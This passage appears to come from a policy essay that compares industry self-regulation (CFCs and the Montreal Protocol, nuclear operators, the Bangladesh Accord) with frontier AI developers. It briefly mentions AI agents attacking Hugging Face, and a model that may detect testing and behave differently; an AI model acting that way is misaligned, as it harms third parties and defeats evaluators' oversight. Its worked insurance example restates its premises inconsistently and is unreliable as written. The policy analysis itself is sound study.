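Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the claim by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and comparing them with documents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The counts for the substitutes were low and flat before 1987. Relative to the comparison group, the treaty raised patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, with a closer comparison group, gave increases of 135%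 and 180%. Patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989, whereas companies hiding a finished substitute would be expected to patent it as soon as governments signed.

By then the evidence of 1988 had also made tighter rules likely, so the treaty may not be the only cause. But Dugoua's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the substitutes were ready. They fit Maxwell and Briscoe's account better than they might seem to. DuPont knew roughly which chemicals would work and expected to profit from them, but only if governments forced customers to switch. In 1986 it said it could introduce alternatives in about five years, given the right incentives. The regulation helped create the profitable alternative that made DuPont willing to accept being regulated.

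DuPont did not control the consequences. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes, and electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions. An AI developer that asks for a law today also risks consequences it cannot control, which may be one reason Anthropic's draft bill was so cautious.

### The four conditions

The cases suggest four conditions that make companies more likely to accept a binding rule and keep to it: penalties for breaking it, a risk that one company's failure will harm the others, an outsider who can enforce it, and a profitable alternative to the dangerous activity.

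| | Penalties | Shared exposure | Outside enforcer | Profitable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None used | Yes | None | For some waste cuts |
| Nuclear operators | Loss of insurance, shutdown | Yes | Regulator | Partly |
| Bangladesh Accord | Arbitration awards | Partly | Unions and courts | No |
| Montreal Protocol | National laws, trade limits | Partly | Governments | Yes |
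| Frontier developers, December 2026 | Few | Partly | Few | None evident |

Chemical companies were heavily exposed to one another's failures, but that wasn't enough to make Responsible Care reduce their pollution. Clothing brands had no profitable alternative to cheap factories and signed anyway. In all three cases where the rules held, an outsider could impose a penalty. Four selected cases can't prove that such an outsider is necessary, but King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO and similarly concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The chemical association moved partway towards this in 2005 when it made independent certification compulsory, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes.

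Penalties and outside enforcement are mostly missing for frontier developers. California and the EU can impose fines, but neither had stopped a training run by early December 2026. Embedded evaluators are informed outsiders, like the nuclear industry's INPO inspectors, but they have no regulator like the NRC to back them.

Developers could fill part of this gap by contract. Following the example of the Bangladesh Accord, they could promise an independent body that they will not use a new model internally until it has passed certain tests, and let that body take them to arbitration if they break the promise. Such a contract might be enforceable across borders, since more than 170 countries, including China, have joined the convention that obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But a Chinese developer would still have to sign, and a Chinese court could refuse to enforce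 an award that it considered contrary to public policy. It also isn't obvious who would take the unions' role, since the body would need to be independent of the developers and have enough money for a long case against them.

Frontier developers share some exposure to one another's accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Congress responded with proposals that would apply to every frontier developer. But an accident can also help a rival, because customers who no longer trust one company's model can buy another's. Utility customers could not switch so easily.

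A law could increase the exposure by copying the nuclear industry's shared insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 billion, and that all five split the bill for any accident equally. Each then expects to pay

5 × 2% × $2 billion = $200 million a year

Suppose five developers share the cost of accidents equally, and each developer's accidents cost $200 million a year on average. Each developer then pays $200 million a year, of which $160 million is for accidents at the other four, so it has a strong reason to inspect its rivals. But it pays only $40 million a year for its own accidents, instead of the full $200 million, which gives it less reason to be careful. The Price-Anderson Act limits this problem in the nuclear industry by making the insurance of the plant that had the accident pay first.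 No insurance scheme would help with a disaster that left nobody to pay claims.

DuPont had a profitable alternative because a different chemical could keep its customers' food cold with less damage to the ozone layer. But the capabilities that make frontier models useful are often the same ones that make them dangerous. A model that excels at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Developers can sell narrower or cheaper models, and business customers may pay extra for reliable ones, but none of these products yet looks like a replacement for greater capability.

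Dugoua's findings are a reason to think this could change. Nobody had a commercially ready replacement for most uses of CFCs in 1986 either, and research grew rapidly once a binding rule made it profitable. If a regulator blocked powerful models until their developers could show that they were safe, developers would presumably spend far more on inventing better safeguards. But the chemists knew that the answer lay among molecules similar in structure to CFCs, many of which had been known on paper for decades. Researchers who want to make a highly capable model reliably safe don't have a comparable list of candidates.

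### Tests, speed and foreign rivals

Even if developers accepted inspection, the inspectors would have a harder job than those in the other industries. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors. A factory inspector can measure a staircase or calculate whether a column will bear its load, and being inspected doesn't change the column. A model like Astra, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An arbitrator would also struggle to apply a contract that requires a "safe" model if experts disagree about what "safe" means. A contract or law would do better to require specific actions, such as giving evaluators access, reporting incidents and waiting a fixed time before internal use.

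Models also change much faster than nuclear plants. INPO evaluates a plant about every two years, and most of what its inspectors learn is still true when they return. If a developer finishes an important new model every four months, an inspection every two years would cover one model in six. Even a good test may not suit the next model, which might be able to do things the test's designers never considered. Evaluators would have to be present at the developer all the time, and somebody would have to be able to update the tests without renegotiating the whole agreement.

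Foreign competition was a serious problem for DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe report that America's early restrictions on aerosols cost its producers an estimated 20% of the world market, because European governments didn't follow. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that European companies wouldn't gain an advantage. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban products made with CFCs, so a country couldn't easily profit by refusing to join.

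A country that stayed out of an agreement on AI would be much harder to penalise than one that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Governments can restrict the chips a country needs for training, which would probably be the closest equivalent to the protocol's trade measures. But the United States and China would first have to agree on a limit, and neither has shown much sign of wanting one. In 1987 the governments with the largest CFC producers were all allies or close trading partners.

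### Fewer companies and fewer suppliers

Frontier AI is in some respects easier to hold to binding rules than other industries because it has so few companies. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, and the Bangladesh Accord covered more than 1,000 factories, but there are perhaps five leading American AI developers. Placing six evaluators at each, as METR has done at Anthropic, would take only 30 people. A thorough regime would need many more, but it could still inspect every company continuously.

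In a small group, one member is also more likely to take on a burden that benefits everyone. King and Lenox argue that DuPont was so large that it could gain from paying to improve the whole industry's reputation, even if other firms did nothing. CFCs had fewer than half a dozen major producers, and once DuPont had acted, its competitors found it harder to say that a limit was impossible. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators was a smaller and less demanding example of the same effect.

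Maxwell and Briscoe also observe that some companies in an industry usually stand to gain more from a rule than others do. Campaigners and regulators can ally with these companies whatever their motives, forming what Maxwell and Briscoe call "coalitions of the green and the greedy". Anthropic already has outside evaluators, so it is a potential ally for a law that requires them. Legislators can use its support and still refuse clauses that would weaken the law.

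Developers also depend on a few suppliers, which could take the role that the brands played in Bangladesh. The brands had power over factory owners because they could stop buying from a dangerous factory. Chipmakers and cloud companies could likewise agree to supply only developers that admit independent evaluators and follow their safety rules. Developers could then be penalized on the basis of the evaluators' findings without having consented to the arrangement. But a joint refusal to supply might break antitrust law, and a chipmaker would be reluctant to turn away its best customers, so a government would probably have to require it. The penalty would also take time to work, because a developer could keep using the chips it already had.
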